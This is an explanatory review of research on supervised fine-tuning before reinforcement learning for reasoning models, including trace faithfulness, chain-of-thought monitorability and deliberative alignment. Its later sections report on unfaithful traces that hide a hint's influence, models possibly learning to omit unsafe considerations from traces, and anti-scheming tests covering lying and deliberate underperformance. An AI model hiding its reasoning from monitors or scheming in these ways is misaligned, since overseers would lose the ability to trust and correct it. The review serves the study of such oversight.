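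The training rewards suggest why Llama, with its weaker mathematical prior, needed the separate SFT stage more. After SFT, Llama began RL with a reward of about 60%. With LUFFY and ReLIFT, its reward started near zero and never passed 30% in 500 steps. Llama apparently learned much more slowly from expert solutions mixed into RL than from SFT on them beforehand.

Every model in the table learned from R1's solutions, so the comparison shows how best to use a stronger model's solutions but doesn't test direct RL. As a rough reference point, Zeng and colleagues' direct-RL run took the same Qwen model to 80.2% on MATH-500, while SFT-then-RL reached 92.0% here. However, their run used only about 8,000 questions and had different settings.

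### Why the best SFT score can lead to a worse final model

In Limozin and colleagues' work, better SFT also led to better results after RL. However, several studies show that training an SFT model to the highest possible score before starting RL can make the results after RL worse.

Suppose one model always solves the same 60% of the questions and never solves the rest, while another solves each question 40% of the time. The first model scores higher but gives GRPO no mixed groups to learn from. With the second, 98% of groups of eight are mixed, and RL can raise the success rate on every question.

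*Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* tested the relationship on hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters. For Llama3-8B-Instruct, the score after SFT explained only 43% of the variation in the score after RL. Two ways of raising the SFT score were especially misleading:

- **Repeating the same examples.** Eight passes through the data gave a higher SFT score than two, but a clearly lower score after RL. Some repetition was useful, since two passes through half the examples usually beat one pass through all of them.
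- **Choosing short examples.** A 12-billion-parameter Mistral model improved faster on the shortest traces than on a random selection, but finished lower after RL. The short traces were closer to what the model already wrote and so probably had less to teach it.

For Qwen3-4B-Base, repeated SFT substantially raised the score before RL but lowered the score after it. In some cases, SFT-then-RL ended up substantially worse than RL on the base model, which shows that SFT can do harm even when it seems to have worked. Misra and colleagues, whose corrupted traces hardly affected the final model, found essentially no correlation between the scores before and after RL.

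Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning*, varied the SFT loss while keeping the data fixed. They fine-tuned models on about 100,000 correct solutions to logic puzzles, then gave each model the same RL. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the loss that scored best after SFT produced the worst model after RL, worse even than ordinary SFT. That loss ignores every token the model gives a low probability, so it may have strengthened what the model already did without teaching it anything new, although the experiment doesn't establish this.

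### Choosing an SFT model with RL in mind

*Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* proposes two better predictors of the final score: the model's loss on reasoning examples kept out of training, and pass@k at a large $k$. When a model is trained on the same examples too many times, its loss on the held-out examples rises even while its test scores improve, and it then gains less from RL. The two predictors explained up to 50 percentage points more of the variation in final scores than the SFT score did.

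Zhang and colleagues found that pass@k at large $k$ did not always rank their models correctly either. The two results are compatible because one study mainly varied the examples and the number of passes over them, while the other varied the loss. A measure that helps developers decide when to stop SFT may be less useful for choosing between training methods.

A more direct remedy is to stop SFT earlier. Li, Huzhang and colleagues (2026), in *Getting Your LLMs Ready for Reinforcement Learning with Lightweight SFT*, recommend stopping when the model's responses are most varied. They measure variety by entropy and by self-BLEU, which measures how similar the responses are in wording. Models chosen this way did better after RL than those chosen for their SFT scores. According to Li and colleagues, SFT can pull a model too far from its original behavior before the usual signs of overfitting appear.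 This supports the Qwen team's preference for a small cold start.

Zhang and colleagues' remedy, PEAR, changes how much each token counts during SFT. It gives less weight to a token if the model being trained would be unlikely to continue from there as the example does. In one version, the weight of token $t$ in a solution of $T$ tokens is

$$G_t = \gamma^{T-t} \prod_{j=t+1}^{T} \frac{\pi_\theta(y_j \mid x, y_{<j})}{\pi_\beta(y_j \mid x, y_{<j})}$$

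where $\pi_\theta$ is the model being trained, $\pi_\beta$ is the model that wrote the example, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor of at most 1. Suppose the writer follows token A with B and C, which it gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8. If the model being trained gives them 0.1 and 0.2, the weight on A is about 0.02/0.72, or 0.03, before the discount. The idea is that SFT should spend little effort on paths that the model will hardly ever take during RL.

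In one of its best results, PEAR raised Qwen3-1.7B-Base's final score on logic puzzles from 13.1% with ordinary SFT to 38.3%. But PEAR gives little weight to solution paths the model would not take on its own, and a model that never solves a kind of problem may need to learn such a path. LUFFY's formula does nearly the opposite, emphasizing expert tokens to which the model assigns low probability. The better choice may depend on whether the model already has a workable method.

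### SFT, memorization and new tasks

Critics of SFT often cite *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, a 2025 paper in which Chu, Zhai and colleagues trained models on a card game and a navigation task, then tested them under changed rules. In the card game, the player combines four cards to make 24, and a king might count as 10 during training but 13 in the test. Models trained with RL performed better under the new rules than models trained with SFT.

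The paper also found that RL itself depended on SFT, which the title leaves out. The starting model did not follow the required output format reliably enough for RL to work, and SFT stabilized the format. The paper is therefore evidence against stopping after SFT, but it supports using SFT first when a model has trouble with the format.

Limozin and colleagues found a similar pattern. After SFT on R1's math solutions, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 24.6% on a set of graduate-level science questions, about the same as guessing among four options. RL on math questions alone raised this to 40.6%. Some of the gain may have come from giving answers in the expected form rather than from better scientific reasoning.

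### When a cold start hurts a vision model

The strongest disagreement about SFT concerns vision-language models, which take images or video as well as text. *VideoAuto-R1* (Liu, Zhuge and colleagues, 2026) compared four versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on questions about videos. The SFT traces came from an existing collection, Video-R1-CoT.

| Training | VideoMME (%) | MVBench (%) | VideoMMMU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
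| None | 66.0 | 67.1 | 54.7 |
| SFT | 60.1 | 64.0 | 53.8 |
| Direct RL | 66.1 | 71.2 | 56.4 |
| SFT-then-RL | 61.7 | 64.3 | 53.5 |

SFT lowered all three scores, and RL recovered little of the loss. On every test, the final model scored below both the original model and the one trained with direct RL. Liu and colleagues blame low-quality traces. Direct RL gained only 0.1 points on VideoMME.

*SFT or RL?* (Chen, Tu and colleagues, 2025) similarly found that SFT lowered vision-language models' performance and that extensive SFT could make later RL less effective, according to a summary in *Reassessing the Role of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2025). Yu, He and colleagues also cite *The Synergy Dilemma of Long-CoT SFT and RL* (2025), in which SFT did better on hard tasks but RL alone gave the best overall results.

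### When a cold start helps one

Yu and colleagues got different results with four Qwen vision-language models. They used about 50,000 traces for SFT and 30,000 questions for RL, all from the same source. The table shows average scores on four tests of mathematics with images:

| Model | Before training (%) | GRPO alone (%) | SFT, then GRPO (%) | DAPO alone (%) | SFT, then DAPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
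| Qwen2-VL-2B | 30.3 | 31.4 | 34.7 | 31.0 | 38.0 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 39.1 | 45.7 | 50.2 | 47.0 | 50.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 41.5 | 47.8 | 51.2 | 49.7 | 51.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 48.9 | 54.2 | 55.2 | 56.0 | 55.9 |

With DAPO, the benefit of SFT shrank steadily with stronger starting models, from 7.0 points for the weakest model to −0.1 for the strongest. With GRPO, the trend was less regular, but the strongest model again gained the least. For that model, DAPO alone beat SFT followed by GRPO, so a better RL method could replace SFT.

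Yu and colleagues attribute the pattern to weak models' lack of successful rollouts. This is probably only part of the explanation, because if the smallest model had a 30% chance of solving each question, 94% of its groups of eight rollouts would contain both successes and failures. Its successes may have been concentrated on a few easy questions, or many may have been lucky guesses, so that training rewarded poor reasoning.

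SFT also needed fewer examples, doing about as well with 2,000 traces as GRPO did with 20,000 questions. This comparison understates what SFT required, because a larger model had to generate and check the traces. With more data, GRPO kept improving while SFT levelled off or got slightly worse.

In some direct-RL runs on the strongest model, the training reward kept rising while test accuracy fell. This happened less when SFT came first. A rising reward is therefore not enough to show that direct RL is working.

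The study may even understate the benefit of SFT, because Yu and colleagues ran SFT in LLaMA-Factory, one of the frameworks in which Limozin and colleagues found the averaging bug.

### Do stronger models and worse traces explain the split?

The strength of the starting model explains only part of the disagreement. It can explain why SFT before RL added little, but not why it lowered scores so much in *VideoAuto-R1*. Both studies tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B. In Yu and colleagues' experiment, SFT changed the model's final score by +1.0 or −0.1 points, depending on the RL method. In *VideoAuto-R1*, it lowered the score by between 2.9 and 6.9 points.

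The traces are a better explanation for the loss. Yu and colleagues first used correct responses from Qwen2.5-VL-7B itself and a larger model in the same family. When they tried SFT on Eureka-Distill, a collection from *The Synergy Dilemma*, scores on tests of general visual understanding dropped more. So at least one of the papers that favored RL alone had used traces that damaged other skills more. Yu and colleagues attribute the damage to these traces differing from the model's own way of responding, which can happen even when traces are correct.

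But that experiment stopped after SFT, so it doesn't show that better traces would have produced a better model after RL. The studies also used different kinds of questions. Yu and colleagues tested mathematics, while many questions about videos depend mainly on seeing what happened. Liu and colleagues found that existing video reasoning models often did as well or better when they answered without reasoning. One of these models scored 65.7% on VideoMME with direct answers and 63.9% with reasoning. On VideoMMMU, which includes more science and mathematics, reasoning raised its score from 52.3% to 55.7%.

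One question asked for the last movement of a dance. The model answered correctly without reasoning, but when it reasoned, it described a leap that was not in the video and chose the wrong answer. SFT on long traces can encourage this kind of error when a question needs little reasoning. Consistent with this, the cold start did the least damage on VideoMMMU.

To separate the effects of the traces from those of the task, researchers could train models on each set of traces with the same SFT and RL, then test them on both video and mathematics. For now, the evidence favors a cold start for weak vision models when the traces come from a similar model, and gives little reason to use one on a strong model for questions about what a video shows.

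### Tool use: when a model goes back to memory

Tool use adds a different difficulty, because a model may be able to answer without the tool. In *Co-Evolving Structured Knowledge and Reasoning in Language Models*, a model reads documents and turns them into a database of facts, each with a subject, a relation and a value, such as "Lionel Messi", "football club" and "Inter Miami". To answer a question, the model looks up a subject and a relation, and the database returns the value. During RL, the model builds four versions of the database for each question and writes eight answers with each version. The reward for an answer is its word overlap with the correct answer, and each database gets the average reward of the answers written with it.

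Direct RL failed at this task, and the model went back to relying on memory. Besides a lack of successes, another reason may be that memory is the easier way to earn reward until a model can write valid lookups. The Qwen3 models in the study could answer about 12% of the test questions from memory, so RL could reward answers that didn't use the database.

The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Flash write 6,000 examples of building and using a database for the SFT stage that solved the problem, but about 2,400 were enough. The model seems to have needed the examples mainly to start using the database at all. RL then raised the 4-billion-parameter model's average score from 36.8% to 46.6%.

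In the same paper, one run succeeded without an added SFT stage. For comparison, the researchers trained the same Qwen3 models with Search-R1, which uses RL to teach a model to search ordinary text. With the original prompt, the models often wrote long chains of reasoning and never searched. The researchers changed the tags around the reasoning and added one worked example with three searches to the prompt. Direct RL then worked, and the larger model averaged 49.0%, slightly better than the database method.

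So one example in the prompt could replace an SFT stage for search, but a dedicated prompt could not do so for the database. This is probably because Qwen3 already had a built-in format for calling tools, which Search-R1 used, while the database required new markers and a new kind of query. The built-in format also suggests some earlier fine-tuning, as with Pang and colleagues' Qwen3-8B.

### A specialist task with almost no partial success

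In *Cell-o1*, the reward made early success very unlikely. The model sees a list of the most active genes for each of 8 to 15 cells and must match the cells one-to-one with the same number of cell types. It gets a reward of 1 if every match is correct, 0 if any is wrong, and −1 for an invalid format. Even with eight cells, random matching would succeed only once in 40,320 attempts on average.

Before training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct used the right format 94% of the time and labeled 13.5% of individual cells correctly, but it never got a whole batch right, so learning the format would not be enough. The researchers had OpenAI's o1 attempt about 10,000 batches eight times each, and kept 3,912 fully correct responses for SFT. RL without this stage failed, and responses grew much longer. After both SFT and RL, the model labeled 32.9% of test batches correctly, compared with 19.0% for o1. It could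 surpass o1 because it was fine-tuned only on o1's correct responses and then trained further with RL.

Traces and RL together also did better than SFT on answers alone. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached 24.8% after answer-only SFT, but 11.7% on cells from patients with diseases that were not in the training data. Cell-o1 scored 39.0% on those cells. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain on unseen diseases came from the traces and how much from RL.

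It also doesn't show that direct RL has to fail. The researchers tried a reward that gave partial credit for individual cells, but only on a model that had already been through SFT. The model without SFT already labeled some cells correctly, so partial credit would have given it a signal from the start. Sun and colleagues used partial credit to get RL started on programming puzzles that their model almost never solved.

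## Whether people can read and trust the resulting reasoning

Most of the comparisons so far scored final answers. People also read traces to check a model's work or to catch it cheating, and accuracy doesn't show whether the traces are useful for that.

Suppose a multiple-choice question comes with a remark that a Stanford professor has picked D, and a model answers D because of the remark. It may still write a tidy derivation of D that never mentions the professor. Researchers distinguish three properties of such a trace:

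- legibility, or whether a person can follow it
- faithfulness, or whether its steps support the answer and reflect how the model reached it
- monitorability, or whether a reader can detect a particular behavior from it, such as cheating

The tidy derivation is easy to read but unfaithful, and a reader looking for the professor's influence would miss it. Rahman and colleagues' faithfulness score, which measures whether the steps support the answer, might not detect it either.

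Monitorability also depends on the reader. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, published by OpenAI in December 2025, Guan, Wang and colleagues point out that a faithful trace in French is useless to a monitor that can't read French. They also argue that a trace can be useful without being completely faithful. If a model writes that it plans to tamper with the tests, a monitor can catch it even if the trace leaves out much of the computation.

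### Gibberish from a badly hosted model

R1-Zero's traces mixed languages, and in an earlier experiment even R1, which had a cold start meant to make its reasoning readable, often wrote gibberish. Much of that gibberish seems to have been due to the company hosting the model. *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, an online post, repeated the experiment with a different host. R1 answered 100 graduate-level science questions three times each, and GPT-4o scored the traces, with higher scores for less legible ones.

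| Host | Mean illegibility score | Traces scoring 7 or more | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targon (original run) | 4.3 | 20.3% | 36.6% |
| Novita (new run) | 2.3 | 0% | 40.5% |

R1 was also more accurate on Novita than on Targon, so Targon had probably set it up badly. The person who ran the original experiment found the new results convincing. Neither run included R1-Zero, so the results don't show how much of R1's legibility came from SFT.

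*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) adds a second measure, coverage, which is whether a trace contains all the reasoning a person would need to produce the same output. Another language model scored several frontier models high on both legibility and coverage.

Traces look less useful when the reader is a weaker model. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) collected 84,396 traces from 12 open models. They gave small models increasingly long portions of each trace and measured how often the small models then solved the problem. More accurate models tended to write less helpful traces (correlation −0.39). GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate but ranked 11th for helpfulness.

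R1 ranked third, while a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model fine-tuned on R1's outputs ranked tenth. Imitating R1's traces apparently didn't make the Qwen model's traces equally helpful. But the two models differ greatly in size, so SFT may not be the cause of the gap.

### Whether the answer depends on the trace

The most direct evidence on what SFT does for reasoning comes from Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*. They cut each trace short at every token and made the model answer immediately. If the model already gives its eventual answer a high probability after a few words, the rest of the trace hardly matters. Their measure, the causal importance of reasoning (CIR), is

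$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \mathrm{JS}\big(\text{Bernoulli}(p_k)\,\|\,\text{Bernoulli}(p_T)\big)$$

Here $p_k$ is the probability of the final answer after the first $k$ of $T$ tokens, and JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ. If the probability is 0.1 throughout the first half of a trace and 0.9 throughout the second, the CIR is 0.27, using base-2 logarithms. If the probability is 0.9 from the first token, the CIR is zero.

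A second measure, sufficiency of reasoning (SR), tests whether the trace makes sense on its own. GPT-4o-mini reads the trace with the answer removed and guesses the answer twice, once with the question and once without. SR is the share of traces for which the two guesses match. The measure is lenient because two identical wrong guesses count as a match.

Yu and colleagues first ran RL on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct without SFT on traces, using 40 kinds of puzzle. CIR fell on 19 of them and SR fell on 17. CIR ended below 0.1 on 18, which means the model's answer was largely fixed before it wrote any reasoning.

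They then trained the model to answer without a reasoning trace. On puzzles where both measures had ended below 0.15, this version was about 5 points more accurate on average than the one that reasoned. On the other puzzles, the version that reasoned was 18 points more accurate. Outcome rewards can therefore improve a model's answers even as its traces stop contributing to them.

For eight of the puzzles with scores near zero, Yu and colleagues added a short SFT stage before RL. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote the reasoning traces for this stage as if teaching a student. The SFT loss covered only the trace, not the final answer, so the model learned how to work through the puzzles.

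| Expert traces used in SFT | CIR after RL | SR after RL |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18 to 0.28 | 0.45 to 0.5 |
| 64 | about 0.4 | about 0.65 |
| 512 | about 0.4 | about 0.75 |

In one puzzle, the model has to mirror a grid of numbers and then crop it. Without SFT, its traces often shrank to a vague plan. After SFT on 64 traces and then RL, it wrote out the grid after each operation, so a reader could find the step where it went wrong. Final accuracy also rose, from about 30% without SFT to between 50% and 63% with the larger sets of traces.

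This is good evidence that even a tiny first stage can make a model rely more on its written reasoning. But the researchers chose these eight puzzles because RL alone had gone badly on them, so the benefit would probably be smaller elsewhere.

Adding either CIR or SR to the reward was another remedy, and it required no expert traces. When Yu and colleagues tried this, both measures generally rose and accuracy stayed about the same. A model could inflate SR by copying the question into its trace, but the gains remained after they removed paraphrases of the question. The extra rewards didn't reliably raise accuracy on puzzles the model almost never solved, because they add no information about how to solve them.

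Other researchers have found that rewarding only the answer can damage the reasoning. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) reports that GRPO made unfaithful steps worse in small models' traces, even when the answers were correct. In *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026), RL generally made vision-language models' reasoning less faithful. Rewarding faithfulness helped keep traces and answers consistent, but when this reward was combined with misleading training examples, the models collapsed onto shortcuts.

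*Drop the Act* (2026) targets text that a model writes after it has committed to an answer. It trains a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity, to detect such text, and uses the probe to filter rewards during RL. This reduced such text by 11% to 100% across four domains.

### Catching a model from its trace

Guan and colleagues measure monitorability by multiplying the share of real cases a monitor catches by the share of innocent cases it clears. They call the product g-mean². A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72, while one that flips a coin scores 0.25.

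Hints make this harder to measure, because a model may pick the hinted answer even without the hint. If it picks D 25% of the time without the professor's remark and 85% of the time with it, the remark must be responsible for at least 60 of every 85 D answers. A monitor gets full credit for detection if it flags at least 71% of those answers.

OpenAI tracked monitorability during RL on early versions of o3 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max. Monitorability rose at the start of both runs and then stayed fairly steady, apart from a notable drop in the middle of the Codex run. Guan and colleagues conclude that RL doesn't materially reduce monitorability at the current frontier, but caution that they have evidence from only two runs. Neither run had a counterpart with a different first stage, so they provide little evidence about the effect of SFT.

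Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, found that the change depends on the training questions. They ran RL on two small models that had already been through a cold start, Qwen3-4B and a 1.5-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on R1's outputs. These are the average changes in g-mean² on a set of science, coding and general tests:

| Questions used in RL | Best gain in steps 0–300 | Further change in steps 300–800 |
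|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All subjects | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

The early gains are probably overstated because they are measured from the starting model to the best checkpoint of the first 300 steps, and the best of several noisy scores tends to be too high.

A higher monitorability score also didn't mean that the answer depended more on the trace. As scores rose, attention from the answer to the prompt increased, while attention to the reasoning often fell. Xiong and colleagues warn of a "false sense of monitorability", since a model that attends closely to the prompt may mention a hint without using its written reasoning to reach the answer. Attention is only a rough guide to what a model uses, so they also changed the conclusion of some traces and checked whether the answer changed too.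 The results of the two kinds of test mostly agreed for Qwen3-4B. For the smaller model, they agreed in mathematics but less consistently on general questions.

This distinction helps explain why RL looks harmful in Yu and colleagues' experiments and mostly harmless in OpenAI's. A model can settle on an answer immediately and still mention the hint that led to it, which gives it a low CIR but high monitorability. The lack of a cold start before RL in Yu and colleagues' models may also matter. The tasks and model sizes also differed, so only the comparison within Yu and colleagues' study isolates the effect of SFT.

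The studies also seem to disagree about length. OpenAI found that longer traces were generally easier to monitor, but when Xiong and colleagues raised the maximum response length during RL from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens, average monitorability fell from 0.36 to 0.29. Both results could be right, because OpenAI mostly varied how long finished models reasoned, whereas Xiong and colleagues changed the length limit while training a very small model.

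The traces are still incomplete. *TRACE* (2026), citing Chen and colleagues, reports that when RL-trained reasoning models exploit a hint, they reveal it only a minority of the time.

### Deliberative alignment: SFT on a written policy

The best-known use of SFT-then-RL for safety is a method that OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) introduced for its o-series models. It teaches a model the text of a safety policy and how to reason about it:

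1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, without safety data.
2. It puts the relevant part of the policy in the model's prompt and samples responses to safety-related requests. The traces discuss the policy, and a reward model that can see the policy filters the responses.
3. It removes the policy from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on what remains, so the model learns to recall the policy unaided.
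4. It runs RL, with the policy-aware reward model providing part of the reward.

In OpenAI's example, a user asks, in a simple code, how to take payments for a porn site without the police tracing them, and tells the model not to print the decoded message. The model decodes the request in its trace, cites the policy against helping people break the law, and refuses.

People write the policy, but not the traces or the answers. Like a decomposition template, the policy guides reasoning across many requests, but it sets out rules rather than a fixed sequence of steps.

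OpenAI reports that o1 was better than GPT-4o at refusing harmful requests and also refused fewer harmless ones. That comparison doesn't separate the effects of supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and o1 was also a stronger reasoner.

*SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* comes closer to an ablation. Researchers gave Gemini's usual SFT to versions of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had only been pretrained. To their surprise, these models scored much like the production versions on a range of safety tests, so SFT seems to account for most of Gemini's measured safety behavior. But Gemini's SFT data differs from OpenAI's policy traces, and the experiment doesn't show what RL would have achieved without SFT.

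Other groups have had less success with SFT. *Beyond SFT* (2025) found that safety traces from DeepSeek-based models transferred poorly to a model with a different architecture, and that too much SFT harmed reasoning. It argues for adding RL. Google used an SFT mixture made for its own models, which may be why it did better. *Mitigating the Safety–Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment* (2026) found no benefit from putting safety rules directly into the training data, and instead lets the model look up the rules when it needs them.

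Deliberative alignment can also leave unsafe behaviors from the base model in place. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) found this in models that learned safety reasoning from stronger ones.

*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* later applied the method to scheming, in which a model pursues its own goals while hiding them. According to a summary of the paper, researchers trained o3 and o4-mini on a policy against covert actions, such as lying or deliberately underperforming, then tested them in 26 situations unlike the training ones. Covert actions became much rarer but didn't disappear. Part of the improvement probably came from the models' awareness of their situation, so it is hard to know how they would behave when they don't think they're being tested. Hidden goals could also survive the training, and later training for capabilities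 eroded some of the benefit.

### When a model cites a policy it didn't use

SFT trains the model to write both a discussion of the policy and a refusal, but it doesn't check that the refusal depends on the discussion. A model could recognize a harmful request immediately, decide to refuse, and then discuss the policy only because its training examples always did. The trace would be readable and would cite the right rule, but it wouldn't show how the model decided.

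A model can answer correctly even when its trace does not fit the problem. Valmeekam and colleagues' maze models, for example, found correct paths despite training on traces from other mazes. DeepSeek warned that R1's first-person style could invite unwarranted trust. That warning applies here because SFT can teach a model to sound like a careful thinker whether or not its answers depend on the reasoning it writes.

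Deliberative alignment filters its SFT traces by content, which favors traces that look good to the grader. Guan and colleagues are also concerned that a model might learn from this to stop writing down unsafe considerations while still acting on them, and that RL might not undo the habit.

One experiment applied much stronger pressure by rewarding a model for traces that made its later actions hard to predict. The traces became far shorter, and some ended up as filler words such as "Weasel". Another experiment penalized the model for mentioning three specific topics, and monitorability fell on only one of 13 evaluations. These experiments show that pressure on a trace's content can make it less informative, but neither used deliberative alignment, so they don't show that OpenAI's method has this effect.

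Some of this damage may be reversible. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) took models that researchers had deliberately made hard to monitor and trained them to write more informative traces, without labels for their behavior or feedback from a monitor. The training improved the traces, and in some settings it also made the models' behavior more correct or honest. The method has not yet been tried on monitoring problems that arise naturally in stronger models.

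Developers could test policy traces directly with the methods that Yu and colleagues and Xiong and colleagues used. They could stop a trace before it reaches the policy and make the model answer, or change the trace's conclusion from "disallowed" to "allowed". If the model still refuses, its refusal doesn't depend on the written argument. That may be good in a safety system, since a misleading argument would be less likely to stop the model from refusing, but an overseer couldn't then treat the argument as the reason for the refusal.
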